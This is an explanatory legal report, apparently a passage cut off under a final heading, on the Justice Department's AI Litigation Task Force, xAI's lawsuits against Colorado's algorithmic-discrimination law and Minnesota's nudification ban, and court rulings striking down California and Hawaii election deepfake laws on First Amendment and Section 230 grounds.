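# Court rulings against state AI and online safety laws, and what they offer the Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force

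## The task force, the grounds it can use and its first filings

The AI Litigation Task Force is a unit of the US Department of Justice that challenges state laws on artificial intelligence in court. The Attorney General created it on 9 January 2026, on President Donald Trump's instructions. By then, private plaintiffs had been challenging state laws on AI-made media and online platforms for several years, often successfully. They had defeated California's election deepfake law, AB 2839, on free speech grounds, and a companion law on platforms, AB 2655, under Section 230, a federal statute. The trade association NetChoice had stopped or narrowed platform laws in several states. States had also won some rulings. For example, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, failed to get an early order against California's law on the disclosure of training data. The department can borrow some of the winning arguments,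 but it cannot simply adopt the free speech ones, because those rights belong to the speakers. Its lawyers had to work around that limit in both of its first filings.

### The legal terms

Most of these cases are decided under the First Amendment, which bars government, including the states, from abridging the freedom of speech. A judge usually begins by asking whether the law is content-based, meaning that it restricts speech because of its subject or message. A city's ban on billboards about elections is content-based, while a ban on all billboards above a certain size is neutral. Content-based laws face strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test, which requires a law to serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. If the city banned election billboards because it feared they would mislead voters, the ban would fail if a printed correction could prevent that. Neutral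 rules face intermediate scrutiny, a milder test that requires a law to advance an important interest without burdening much more speech than needed. A limit on loudspeaker volume in a park normally passes.

Compelled speech is speech that the law requires, such as a label, a warning or a published report. Some of these requirements are lawful, such as calorie counts on menus, but others are not, such as making a newspaper print a politician's reply.

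Under preemption, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. For example, states cannot require a different health warning on cigarette packs because Congress has set the wording. Section 230, a 1996 federal law (47 U.S.C. § 230), shields online services from most liability for content supplied by others and preempts state laws that would impose that liability. A restaurant generally cannot sue a review site for hosting a diner's false review, though it can sue the diner.

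In a facial challenge, the plaintiff claims that a law is invalid in all or a substantial share of its applications, not only as applied to the plaintiff. Someone denied a parade permit, for example, can challenge that one refusal or bring a facial challenge to the whole permit law, which is harder to win. A preliminary injunction is a court order that blocks enforcement while a case is pending. The plaintiff must show that it will probably win and that it will meanwhile suffer irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later award of money cannot repair. The judge also weighs the hardship on each side and the public interest. Because the order rests on a prediction of the outcome, a state can lose at this stage and still keep its law. Summary judgment is a final ruling without trial, used when no material fact is in dispute, as when both sides agree on what a statute requires and disagree only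 about whether the Constitution allows it. A statement of interest is a filing in which the federal government gives its view in a case without becoming a party. In a private suit over a damaged embassy building, for instance, the department might file one to explain what the United States owes the foreign government.

### The executive order and the memo

Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on 11 December 2025. In its opening section, he complained that fifty sets of state rules burden companies, especially start-ups, that some states make developers build ideological bias into their models, and that some state laws reach beyond the state's borders. He singled out Colorado's law on "algorithmic discrimination", which he wrote "may even force AI models to produce false results".

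Section 3 of the order gave the Attorney General thirty days to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the President's policy of a "minimally burdensome" national framework. The Attorney General did so on the twenty-ninth day. The memo creating it, the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), names the Attorney General or a designee as chair and the Associate Attorney General as vice chair. Members come from the offices of the Deputy and Associate Attorneys General, the Solicitor General's office and the Civil Division, and may include others. The memo also repeats the order's three grounds for suing.

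One ground is that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade among the states, and courts have long inferred from this a limit on the states themselves, which lawyers call the dormant Commerce Clause. A state may not favour its own businesses over outsiders, or place a burden on interstate trade that clearly exceeds the local benefit. The second rule is known as the *Pike* balancing test, after a 1970 case. The ground is weaker than the order's language about state borders suggests. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California set animal welfare standards for pork raised almost entirely elsewhere, and rejected the idea that a state law is void merely because it changes how companies behave in other states.

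The order's second ground is preemption by "existing Federal regulations", but such regulations are hard to find. Trump himself wrote in the order of a national standard that did not yet exist. The third ground is a catch-all for laws "otherwise unlawful in the Attorney General's judgment", and the task force has to rely on it to use any of the private plaintiffs' First Amendment wins.

The order addresses speech in Section 4, the part on choosing targets, which told the Secretary of Commerce to publish an evaluation of state AI laws within ninety days and identify the onerous ones. At a minimum, the list had to include laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may compel developers or deployers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The concern about truthful outputs is roughly that a model trained on real data may report a real difference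 between groups, and that a state that punishes the difference pushes the developer to hide it and has therefore ordered a falsehood. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) quotes David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, as writing that models should not have to "alter truthful output to comply with DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion policy). The word "truthful" is hard to apply to a hiring tool that ranks applicants, because the tool predicts how people will do a job they have not yet done, and such a prediction is not true or false in the way that a date or a price is.

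### Why the order does not displace state law by itself

An executive order is an instruction from the President to the executive branch, and it does not by itself override state law. Under the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution, the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties do. The Supreme Court applied this limit in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). President George W. Bush had issued a memorandum telling state courts to give effect to an international court's judgment about Mexican prisoners. Texas refused, and the Court sided with Texas because neither Congress nor a treaty had given the President power to set aside the state's procedural rules.

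Federal agencies can preempt state law by regulation, but only with authority that Congress has granted them. Executive Order 14365 reflects these limits. In section 8, Trump directed two advisers to write a legislative proposal that would preempt conflicting state laws, which would be needless if the order itself preempted them. Congress had not passed such a law when the department made its first filing in April 2026.

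In the meantime the order directs two agencies to look for authority they may already have. Under section 6 the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission must open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would preempt state ones. He has ninety days to do so once Commerce publishes its list, but Commerce missed its deadline of 11 March. The list was still unpublished on 29 April, according to *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026), a client alert from the law firm Jenner & Block. Under section 7 the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission must issue a policy statement explaining when the federal ban on deceptive business practices preempts state laws that require changes to truthful outputs. The task force could cite that statement in court but could not rest a case on it, because a policy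 statement is only the agency's reading of its statute, and since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) judges decide for themselves what a federal statute means.

### Colorado: xAI v. Weiser

SB 24-205, the Colorado law that Trump had singled out, required developers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. A system was high-risk if it played a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and schooling. Developers also had to disclose how they assessed and reduced the risk of discrimination. xAI, which makes the Grok language model, sued Colorado's Attorney General, Phil Weiser, on 9 April 2026, before the law was due to take effect on 30 June.

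Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026) sets out xAI's claims against the statute. On speech, xAI argued that the law discriminated by content and viewpoint because the company would have to retrain or constrain Grok until its answers matched Colorado's view of fairness. It also argued that the disclosure duties compelled speech. On commerce, it argued that the law would apply to a system anywhere that affected a single Colorado resident. It further argued that terms such as "reasonable care" were too vague to obey, and that the law violated equal protection, the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee that a state will not treat people differently by race, sex and similar traits without sufficient justification.

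On 24 April the department moved to join the case, raising only the last of these. Its complaint has two counts. The first challenges liability for disparate impact, meaning unequal results for different groups, even if unintended. The department argued that companies facing this liability on "statistics alone" will adjust their models until the disparity disappears. In hiring or admissions, where one applicant's gain is another's loss, it argued, this means treating somebody worse because of race or sex, so the state has in effect ordered intentional discrimination. The second count concerns an exemption for systems that widen a pool of applicants or customers "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination", which the department read as permission to discriminate intentionally.

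The second count is more straightforward because it rests on the statute's wording. The first depends on a prediction about how companies would behave. Colorado could answer that its law defined algorithmic discrimination as *unlawful* differential treatment or impact, and required reasonable care rather than equal numbers. The department argued, in a passage of the complaint quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, that companies would have to act before any court had found anything unlawful, so "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance". No judge has ruled on either count.

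Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* called the intervention the administration's first move in court against state AI regulation. It is unclear whether the task force was responsible for it. Cooper and colleagues noticed that the department's press statement did not mention the task force, and that the complaint did not mention interstate commerce, the first ground in the order. The statement, the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Intervenes in xAI lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026), first quotes the head of the Civil Rights Division, which the January memo does not list as a member. It then quotes the head of the Civil Division, which the memo does list, repeating the order's charge about "false results". The complaint also cites the order's policy, and the filing did the work that Trump had assigned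 to the task force, whether or not the task force drafted it.

Weiser, who had expressed reservations about the law himself, did not oppose the intervention. On 27 April Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted a joint request to freeze the case. Colorado may not bring investigations or enforcement actions under SB 24-205, or any law that replaces it in the same legislative session, for violations that occur up to fourteen days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI must make that request within 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules under whichever law is then in place. Cooper and colleagues described the state as promising not to enforce the law against xAI, but the judge's order is not limited to xAI.

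The clause about replacement soon mattered, because SB 26-189, introduced on 1 May, repealed the old statute and re-enacted it in a different form. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, described the new law as narrower than its predecessor, which never took effect, and gave its start date as 1 January 2027. The lawsuit survived the repeal, although repeal often ends a case by leaving the court nothing to block. McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked* explains that the April order also covers the new act. The department's complaint quotes provisions of the repealed law, and the order allows xAI to file an amended complaint if it needs one.

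Colorado was still holding hearings on draft rules on 26 October. That day, Crenshaw (2026) objected for the US Chamber of Commerce, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, that final rules would arrive only shortly before the law took effect. xAI's 28 days had therefore not begun. The docket listed the case as open in mid-November, and its latest entries, from 2 October, record a lawyer's withdrawal. The department's best-known intervention against a state AI law has coincided with a pause and a rewrite but has produced no ruling on the merits.

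### Minnesota: xAI v. Ellison

Minnesota's HF 1606 bars website operators, software developers and others from letting users make realistic images that show an intimate body part of an identifiable person when the original photo did not show it. Companies face civil penalties of up to $500,000, and victims can sue. The state senate passed the bill unanimously. xAI sued the state's Attorney General, Keith Ellison, on 27 July 2026, before the law was due to take effect on 1 August. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* lists only First Amendment theories, namely that the law is a content-based restriction on speech and that it is overbroad. Overbreadth is a form of facial challenge in which a plaintiff argues that a law restricts too much protected speech along with the speech the state may ban.

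The department filed its statement of interest on 18 August, the day before the scheduled injunction hearing. The case is more politically awkward than the one in Colorado, because Minnesota defends HF 1606 partly as a response to child sexual abuse material that users make with tools such as Grok. In section 8 of the executive order, Trump told his advisers not to propose preempting lawful state measures on child safety. That restriction applies to the proposal for Congress, and section 3, which covers litigation, has no similar exception.

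On 31 July, Judge Donovan Frank refused xAI a temporary restraining order (a shorter emergency version of an injunction) because the company had asked for it three days before the law took effect and almost three months after the governor signed it. He refused a preliminary injunction on 4 September for much the same reason, saying that a company in real danger would have moved faster. He found no irreparable harm and held that the balance of harms and the public interest tipped "steeply" towards the state. He did not address xAI's chances of winning on the merits, including its First Amendment arguments. xAI appealed the same day.

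It did better in the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court in St. Louis. On 2 October that court granted xAI an injunction that put the law on hold during the appeal, according to a Reuters report carried by MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), citing CBS Minnesota, adds that the one-sentence order gave no reasons.

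The judges must have disagreed with Frank on some point, since he had found that xAI met none of the conditions he examined. They may have relied on the Supreme Court principle from *Elrod v. Burns* (1976) that losing the freedom to speak even briefly is irreparable harm. A court that applies this principle to xAI has to think the speech claim is at least plausible. But the judges did not disclose in their order whether they relied on it, and they left the appeal itself undecided. xAI's own account of the facts also gives the state an argument. The company told the court that its Grok Imagine tool already has "rigorous protections" against such images of real people. If so, the law mostly forbids what xAI says it already prevents, and the remaining harm to the company is the risk of a large penalty when a user gets past the filter.

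### Who may raise which argument

The United States can sue a state to defend federal supremacy. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the department sued on the ground that federal immigration law preempted a state statute, and won on three of the four provisions in dispute. An older precedent, *In re Debs* (1895), concerns commerce. The Supreme Court allowed the government an injunction against a rail strike that obstructed the mail and interstate trade, although no statute expressly authorised the suit. The first two grounds in the executive order are of this kind. A private company with something at stake can raise them too, as xAI did with the commerce ground in Colorado.

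The department would find it harder to sue over free speech, because a state that restricts xAI's speech has not restricted the speech of the United States. The closest authority comes from suits over other constitutional rights. In *United States v. City of Philadelphia* (1980), the department sued a city and its police over an alleged pattern of brutality and claimed an implied power to enforce the residents' rights under the Fourteenth Amendment. The Third Circuit rejected the suit, noting that Congress had considered giving the Attorney General a general power of that kind in 1957, 1960 and 1964 and had declined each time. The Fourth and Ninth Circuits had already reached similar results in cases about patients in state institutions. Since the First Amendment binds the states only through the Fourteenth, the same reasoning would apply to a federal suit based only on xAI's freedom of speech.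 Congress later authorised suits over institutions and over police misconduct in separate statutes, but neither covers a case like xAI's.

A 2021 ruling gives the department some support. The department had sued Texas over an abortion law that the legislature wrote to avoid ordinary court review, and a federal judge in Austin held that the United States could sue to protect the constitutional rights of Texans. The Fifth Circuit suspended his order within days, and the Supreme Court took the case but dismissed it without deciding the question. A task force lawyer could cite the judge's ruling, but it would be weak support for a campaign against state laws. Federal action in that case was usually justified on the ground that private people could not easily sue for themselves, which does not apply when the injured party is xAI.

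The Colorado case shows one way around this limit. Congress declined in 1964 to let the Attorney General start such suits at will, but 42 U.S.C. § 2000h-2 lets the United States intervene in a private equal protection case once the Attorney General certifies that the case is of general public importance. Chief Judge Daniel Domenico granted the department's motion the day it was filed, because the statute left him no choice. This probably explains why the department pleaded only equal protection. xAI's suit included an equal protection claim, which allowed the department to intervene, and xAI was already making the free speech arguments itself. If xAI wins on free speech, the department gets the result it wanted without having to prove that it could have sued on its own.

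The department could not use that route in Minnesota because xAI brought no equal protection claim. But it can file a statement of interest without a claim. Under 28 U.S.C. § 517, the Attorney General may send a lawyer to attend to the interests of the United States in any pending suit, so the department can give a judge its view of another party's First Amendment rights without showing any injury of its own. The filing leaves the department dependent on the company, however, because it does not allow the department to seek an injunction, appeal, or continue the case if xAI settles. It also cannot correct the plaintiff's mistakes. Judge Frank ruled against xAI because the company had waited too long to sue, and a federal brief on free speech could not have changed that.

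### The new task force of November 2026

In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence" in official documents, and on 5 November the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force. Stanciuc (2026), in *US Justice Department sets up AI task force*, cited a Nextgov report that it will absorb the AI Litigation Task Force under an internal memo Attorney General Todd Blanche approved on 13 October. Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, wrote that the new task force coordinates the department's criminal and civil enforcement on AI and serves as its main link to the White House.

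One of the new group's two leaders is the Associate Attorney General, Stanley Woodward. The January memo had also made the Associate Attorney General vice chair of the old unit. The new group's job is much wider, because Trump had given the January task force the "sole responsibility" of challenging state laws, while its successor also pursues foreign states, criminal gangs and companies that use AI for fraud. On 3 December the Department of Justice (2026), in coordination with the new group, announced guidance on how prosecutors will judge the compliance programmes of companies that develop or use AI.

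## The First Amendment ruling on California's election deepfake law

AB 2839 was a California law against deceptive AI-made or digitally altered media in elections. It applied to people who distribute deepfakes, which are video, images or audio that realistically imitate a real person. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 17 September 2024. Fifteen days later, John Mendez, a federal judge in Sacramento, blocked nearly all of it with a preliminary injunction (*Kohls v. Bonta*, U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2024). On 29 August 2025, he granted summary judgment against the law, relying on constitutional rights alone (*Kohls v. Bonta*, Mendez, 2025). Other speakers can invoke those rights more easily than the Justice Department can.

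### The parody video and the statute

Christopher Kohls makes political videos as Mr Reagan and had about 360,000 YouTube subscribers. On 26 July 2024 he posted "Kamala Harris Campaign Ad PARODY", in which an AI imitation of the Vice President's voice calls her "the ultimate diversity hire". Elon Musk shared it on X the same day, and his post drew more than 100 million views. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law professors' blog, Musk did not mention that the video was a parody or that AI had generated it. Governor Newsom replied two days later that manipulating a voice in such an ad should be illegal. The legislature then passed AB 2839 and a companion bill on platforms, AB 2655. Kohls's lawyers, the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, sued minutes after Newsom signed the bills, according to their chronology of the case, *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024). The Babylon Bee, a satirical news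 site, and Kelly Chang Rickert, who also posts political humour, joined him later.

The law made it illegal to distribute, knowingly and "with malice", an election communication containing "materially deceptive" content, meaning content digitally created or altered so that a reasonable person would take it for an authentic record. It covered fake depictions of a candidate if they were "reasonably likely" to harm the candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. It also covered fake depictions of election officials, elected officials, ballots or voting machines if they were reasonably likely to falsely undermine confidence in a result. The ban began 120 days before any California election. It ended with the election for depictions of candidates and 60 days later for the rest. State officials, candidates and anyone who received the content could sue. A recipient could claim damages and legal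 fees, even from a person who had only reposted it.

Kohls's video appears to meet every condition. Harris was a candidate and never said the words. California told the judge that a voter who saw the video could have concluded it was real. A viewer could easily argue that it was likely to hurt her chances. Kohls posted it 102 days before the November election, inside the window but before the law existed. The law took effect when it was signed, 49 days before the vote, so anyone who posted or shared the video from then on risked a lawsuit.

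Kohls's video had the word "parody" in its title, but AB 2839 exempted satire only if it carried a notice that the media "has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody". In a video, the notice had to stay on screen throughout, in letters at least as large as any other text. The notice would have filled the whole frame of Kohls's video.

### Why the law faced strict scrutiny

Mendez found that AB 2839 discriminated by content, viewpoint and speaker. It was content-based because it applied only to fakes about candidates, officials and voting. It discriminated by viewpoint because it punished only fakes that harmed a candidate or undermined confidence in an election. A fake video of a candidate rescuing a drowning child needed no label, while a fake of the same candidate walking past the child was illegal. It discriminated by speaker because candidates could post labelled fakes of themselves,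 and broadcasters and websites did not have to pay damages, while speakers such as Kohls were, in Mendez's words, "categorically barred". That description is too strong, because the satire exemption let Kohls post with a label.

The viewpoint finding is also open to the objection that defamation law likewise reaches only damaging falsehoods, yet courts do not treat it as viewpoint discrimination. The finding mattered because the Supreme Court held in *Iancu v. Brunetti* (2019) that lawful applications cannot save a law that discriminates by viewpoint. Mendez relied on *Brunetti* to reject California's request that he weigh the law's valid applications against its invalid ones, as *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) normally requires in a facial challenge. He added that the law would fail that comparison anyway.

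The judge could have applied strict scrutiny without finding viewpoint discrimination, because California agreed that a content-based restriction on political expression must pass at least that test. The parties therefore agreed that the law regulated speech and disputed whether it passed.

### California's defence

California mainly argued that the law punished only knowing falsehoods that cause tangible harm, which the First Amendment does not protect. The leading precedent is *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), in which the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that made it a crime to lie about receiving military medals. The justices refused to treat false speech as generally unprotected. A government can still punish lies that cause a recognised kind of harm in some established categories, such as defamation, fraud and impersonating an official.

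California tried to fit AB 2839 into these categories, and Mendez compared it with them element by element. Defamation law compensates people for injury to their reputation, but AB 2839 required only that harm be "reasonably likely", and it also covered harm to "electoral prospects", which is much harder to define. Fraud requires that somebody relied on the lie and lost something as a result, and AB 2839 required neither. He thought the biggest difference was that AB 2839 let a stranger who disliked a video sue its maker, while a defamation claim belongs to the person defamed. He warned that letting almost anyone sue would invite malicious lawsuits, which could discourage protected speech.

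In the 2024 order, the judge made a weaker version of this argument. He cited *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) to support the claim that even deliberate lies about the government are protected. *Sullivan* bars libel suits on behalf of the government itself, but it lets an individual official recover damages for a deliberate or reckless lie about that official. Harris is an individual, so *Sullivan* does not show that a lie about her is protected. In 2025 he relied on *Alvarez* instead.

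California did better on its second argument, that it had to protect elections, because Mendez accepted that this interest was compelling. He cited robocalls before the 2024 New Hampshire primary in which a voice resembling President Joe Biden's told people not to vote, and expert evidence that deepfakes can confuse voters and keep some from voting. But the state lost because it had not shown that it needed a law this broad.

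### The narrower laws the judge suggested

Under strict scrutiny, California had to prove that less restrictive measures would fail. Mendez named several. The state could ban only lies that cause legally recognised harm, such as those that actually intimidate voters or interfere with voting. It could ban false statements about the time, place or manner of voting, which are easy to check. It could let only the injured candidate sue. It could also rely on existing defamation, privacy and copyright law, on public education, or on fact-checking. The plaintiffs' expert cited Community Notes, X's system for letting users attach corrections to posts, as proof that fact-checking already works on a large scale.

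A law drafted along these lines could cover a fake recording that gives voters the wrong election date without covering the Harris parody. But it would miss other damaging fakes, such as a realistic recording of a candidate admitting to a bribe. The candidate could sue for defamation, but the case would not finish before the vote. California's expert argued that deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too fast for anyone to correct, which is a serious objection to relying on counter-speech, especially for a fake released the night before an election. In his 2024 order, Mendez quoted Justice Louis Brandeis's statement that the remedy for falsehood is more speech, which begins with the condition "If there be time". A ban limited to the last few days of a campaign would fit that condition better than one lasting 120 days, though Mendez did not discuss a shorter ban.

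He also held that the law was too vague, because people cannot know in advance what will harm a candidate's prospects. For example, he said, a fake video of a candidate calling for open borders might please her supporters and offend everyone else. At the August 2025 hearing, the state's lawyer would not say whether AB 2839 covered the Harris video that had prompted the law.

### The label on satire

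Mendez treated the disclaimer that the law required on satire as compelled speech and applied strict scrutiny. California had argued for the milder test that courts apply to disclosures such as notices of who paid for a campaign ad. Mendez reasoned that Kohls was making comedy, and that forcing a comedian to announce the joke changes what the comedian is saying. He wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke". The label would also have failed the milder test because it could fill the whole screen. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had earlier rejected a health warning that took up 20% of an advertisement.

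In 2024 Mendez left only one part of the law in place, which required candidates' audio-only recordings of themselves to include a spoken disclosure at the beginning, at the end and every two minutes. Neither side had raised it, and he thought it reasonable on its face. In 2025 he struck it down with the rest because it singled out one group of speakers. California also asked him to delete the font-size rule and keep a smaller label. He refused because the remaining label would have applied to satire but not to serious attempts to deceive.

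That reasoning does not rule out every label. In the 2024 order he wrote that labelling requirements might be constitutional "if narrowly tailored enough", and in the 2025 ruling he objected partly because only jokes had to be labelled. A state could try requiring a small notice on all deceptive election media, humorous or not. His holding that compelled political speech faces strict scrutiny would still be an obstacle.

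### Who the ruling protects

The 2024 injunction barred California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, and its Secretary of State from enforcing nearly all of AB 2839. The permanent injunction bars them from enforcing it only "against the named Plaintiffs" (Kohls, the Babylon Bee and Rickert). Mendez gave no reason for the change, but in June 2025 the Supreme Court had held in *Trump v. CASA* that federal judges generally cannot issue injunctions broader than the plaintiffs need. The law therefore remains in the statute book. A satirist outside the case could cite the decision in defence, but a district court's ruling binds only the parties, so other judges do not have to follow it.

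California appealed neither decision. Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees* (March 2026), written for the Babylon Bee and others, confirmed that the state had let the AB 2839 judgment stand. The appeal now before the Ninth Circuit concerns AB 2655. The plaintiffs rely heavily on Mendez's reasoning and have asked the court to rule on free speech grounds as an alternative to Section 230. If the court does so, his arguments could become binding across the western states. Otherwise they will not bind other judges, though one in Hawaii has already adopted much of his reasoning.

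### Minnesota and Hawaii

Minnesota's 2023 law prohibits sharing deepfakes with intent to injure a candidate or influence an election. Kohls challenged the Minnesota law ten days after suing California, joined by Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator who had reposted Musk's copy of the Harris video. In January 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2025) denied them a preliminary injunction. The Eighth Circuit upheld the denial on 9 February 2026 in *Kohls v. Ellison*, an opinion by Chief Judge Steven Colloton.

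Neither court decided whether the law violates the First Amendment. Kohls lost because he had not shown that the law threatened him, so he lacked standing. The Minnesota statute covers only deepfakes realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe, and he had labelled his video a parody. Franson's repost had no such label, so she could sue. But she had waited 16 months after the law passed to ask for an injunction, and Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) quotes Colloton as writing that this undercut the "sense of urgency" such a request normally carries. Her case can continue without the injunction. In March the plaintiffs asked the full Eighth Circuit to rehear the appeal. Their lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026) objected that the word "parody" appears only in the video's title, not in the video itself.

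The same video was thus believable enough to violate California's law but too obviously a joke to violate Minnesota's. The two statutes define a deepfake in similar words, but California's also had a special rule for satire, which makes sense only if unlabelled satire is otherwise illegal. California had also told Mendez that voters might believe the video. Kohls's defeat in Minnesota still helped him, because clearly labelled parody is legal there under the Eighth Circuit's reading.

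X Corp. brought its own suit against the Minnesota law in 2025. Internet Cases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025) reports that the judge paused X's constitutional claims until the Kohls appeal ended but let its Section 230 claim proceed. X then asked for an early ruling on that claim and lost. *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law* (Weld, 2025), published that December, reports that the judge found X had not shown it could be harmed. FindLaw explains that X had cited no injury under the law and, though its users might face charges, the company probably would not because it seemed unlikely to spread deepfakes recklessly itself.

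These rulings show that problems with timing and standing can hurt a challenge to a state AI law. Judge Frank cited the Minnesota district court's decision against Kohls and Franson when he refused xAI's late request for an emergency order against the state's ban on AI-made nude images (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026).

The Babylon Bee won outright against Hawaii's Act 191, which made it a crime to recklessly distribute deceptive election media from February of each election year until the general election. A first offence was a petty misdemeanour. The Bee sued in June 2025 with Dawn O'Brien, a Hawaii resident who wanted to post AI images of Governor Josh Green holding signs such as "Free speech is cancelled". On 30 January 2026, three days before the restrictions were due to resume, Judge Shanlyn Park of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii granted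 them summary judgment in *Babylon Bee v. Lopez* (2026).

Park followed Mendez on most points and quoted his line about killing the joke. She too found that the state had a compelling interest in honest elections but that the law was broader than that interest required. The state's own expert agreed that people with better media skills are less likely to believe deepfakes, which helped the plaintiffs. He objected that teaching those skills would cost more than a ban, but Park answered that a state may not sacrifice speech for efficiency. The state's lawyer also conceded that the law could apply to a private message seen by one person.

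She was more cautious than Mendez about finding viewpoint discrimination. Act 191 covered media that might sway voters in either direction, so she found no such discrimination in its wording. She expected it in practice, because a candidate who gains from a fake has no reason to sue. Her injunction is broader than his because it bars the state officials from enforcing Act 191 at all. In *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, Calvert (2026) welcomed the decision as a victory for satirical commentary and called the law overly broad.

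### What the task force can take from the rulings

*Kohls* and *Babylon Bee* give the AI Litigation Task Force a strong argument against state laws that restrict AI-made media about public affairs because of its content. Two judges in different states have now held that using AI to make political speech does not reduce its First Amendment protection. But such laws are not the administration's main concern. Hawaii's Act 191 even exempted the developers of tools used to make deepfakes, so it did not burden the AI companies that Trump's executive order set out to relieve.

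The argument is already weaker when the media are not political. A guest on MPR News said in July 2026 that Minnesota's ban on AI-made nude images is probably easier to defend than California's election law was. There is precedent for that view in *State v. Casillas* (2020), in which the Minnesota Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny to a state law against sharing private sexual images without consent and upheld it. That case involved real photographs, but a convincing fake causes its victim much of the same harm.

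The ruling is even weaker support for challenging duties on how companies build or use AI, such as the duty in Colorado's original law to take reasonable care against discrimination. California and Hawaii both conceded that they were regulating speech by subject, but Colorado could argue that it was regulating decisions about jobs and loans. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court explained that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring may force an employer to take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only", but the ban still regulates conduct. A state could argue that a ban on discrimination by software that ranks applicants also regulates conduct. xAI argues that the Colorado law would have made it change what Grok tells people in general, but that argument fits a chatbot's answers better than a hiring score.

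It also assumes that a chatbot's answers are speech, which courts have not settled. Kohls chose his script, used AI to produce the voice and posted the result under his own name, so Mendez could treat the video as Kohls's speech. When a chatbot answers a question, no person has chosen the words. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the maker of a chatbot after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. Judge Anne Conway let it invoke its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any appeals court reviewed her ruling.

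The best argument for First Amendment protection rests on listeners' rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a restriction on foreign political mail because it violated the rights of Americans who wanted to read it, without asking whether the foreign senders had any rights. Developers can also argue that they shape a model's answers through training, much as an editor shapes a newspaper. But Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested in a separate opinion in *Moody* that a company's claim may weaken when it leaves the choices to an AI system, since the First Amendment protects decisions that people make. The Eighth Circuit may have to address the question in xAI's appeal over the nude-image ban, in which the company argues that limiting what its tool can generate limits speech.

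## The Section 230 ruling on platforms' duty to remove deepfakes

AB 2655, the companion to AB 2839, applied to the large platforms that host election deepfakes. On 5 August 2025, Judge Mendez ruled that Section 230 preempts all of AB 2655. He did not decide whether the law violated the First Amendment. Preemption is a better argument for the Justice Department than free speech, because the United States can sue a state to defend federal law without relying on a company's rights. But Section 230 covers only liability for content that somebody else supplied, and AI companies arguably supply their models' output themselves.

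### What AB 2655 required

The law covered websites, apps, search engines and social networks with at least a million California users in the previous twelve months. According to *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026), a platform had to give Californians an easy way to report deceptive election content, defined much as in AB 2839, and answer each report within 36 hours. If the content met the law's conditions, the platform had to remove it within 72 hours of the report. It also had to remove copies of content it had already taken down, once it discovered them or someone pointed them out. The removal duty began 120 days before an election. Fakes posted earlier, up to six months before the vote, needed a label instead, as did some deceptive advertisements.

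Candidates and officials who disagreed with a platform's answer could ask a court to order removal or a label. The Attorney General, district attorneys and city attorneys could sue too. The law provided for court orders, not damages. It gave no remedy to users whose posts a platform had wrongly removed, so a platform that was unsure about a post had good reason to delete it.

Some of the decisions would have been hard. In August 2024 an X account called Kamala HQ posted a five-second clip of JD Vance, then a candidate for Vice President, saying that Democrats attack Republicans as anti-union "and sometimes the shoe fits". The words were all his, but the clip changed his meaning by ending just before he added "but not me and not Donald Trump". A moderator would have had a day and a half to answer a complaint that the edit was deceptive. X received more than 224 million user reports of all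 kinds in the first half of 2024.

Kohls, the Babylon Bee and Rickert had challenged AB 2655 on constitutional grounds in September 2024. X Corp. sued that November. The video platform Rumble did too, according to Alliance Defending Freedom's *Rumble v. Bonta*. Mendez heard the two platforms' claims together with Kohls's case, and only the platforms relied on Section 230.

### How Section 230 applied

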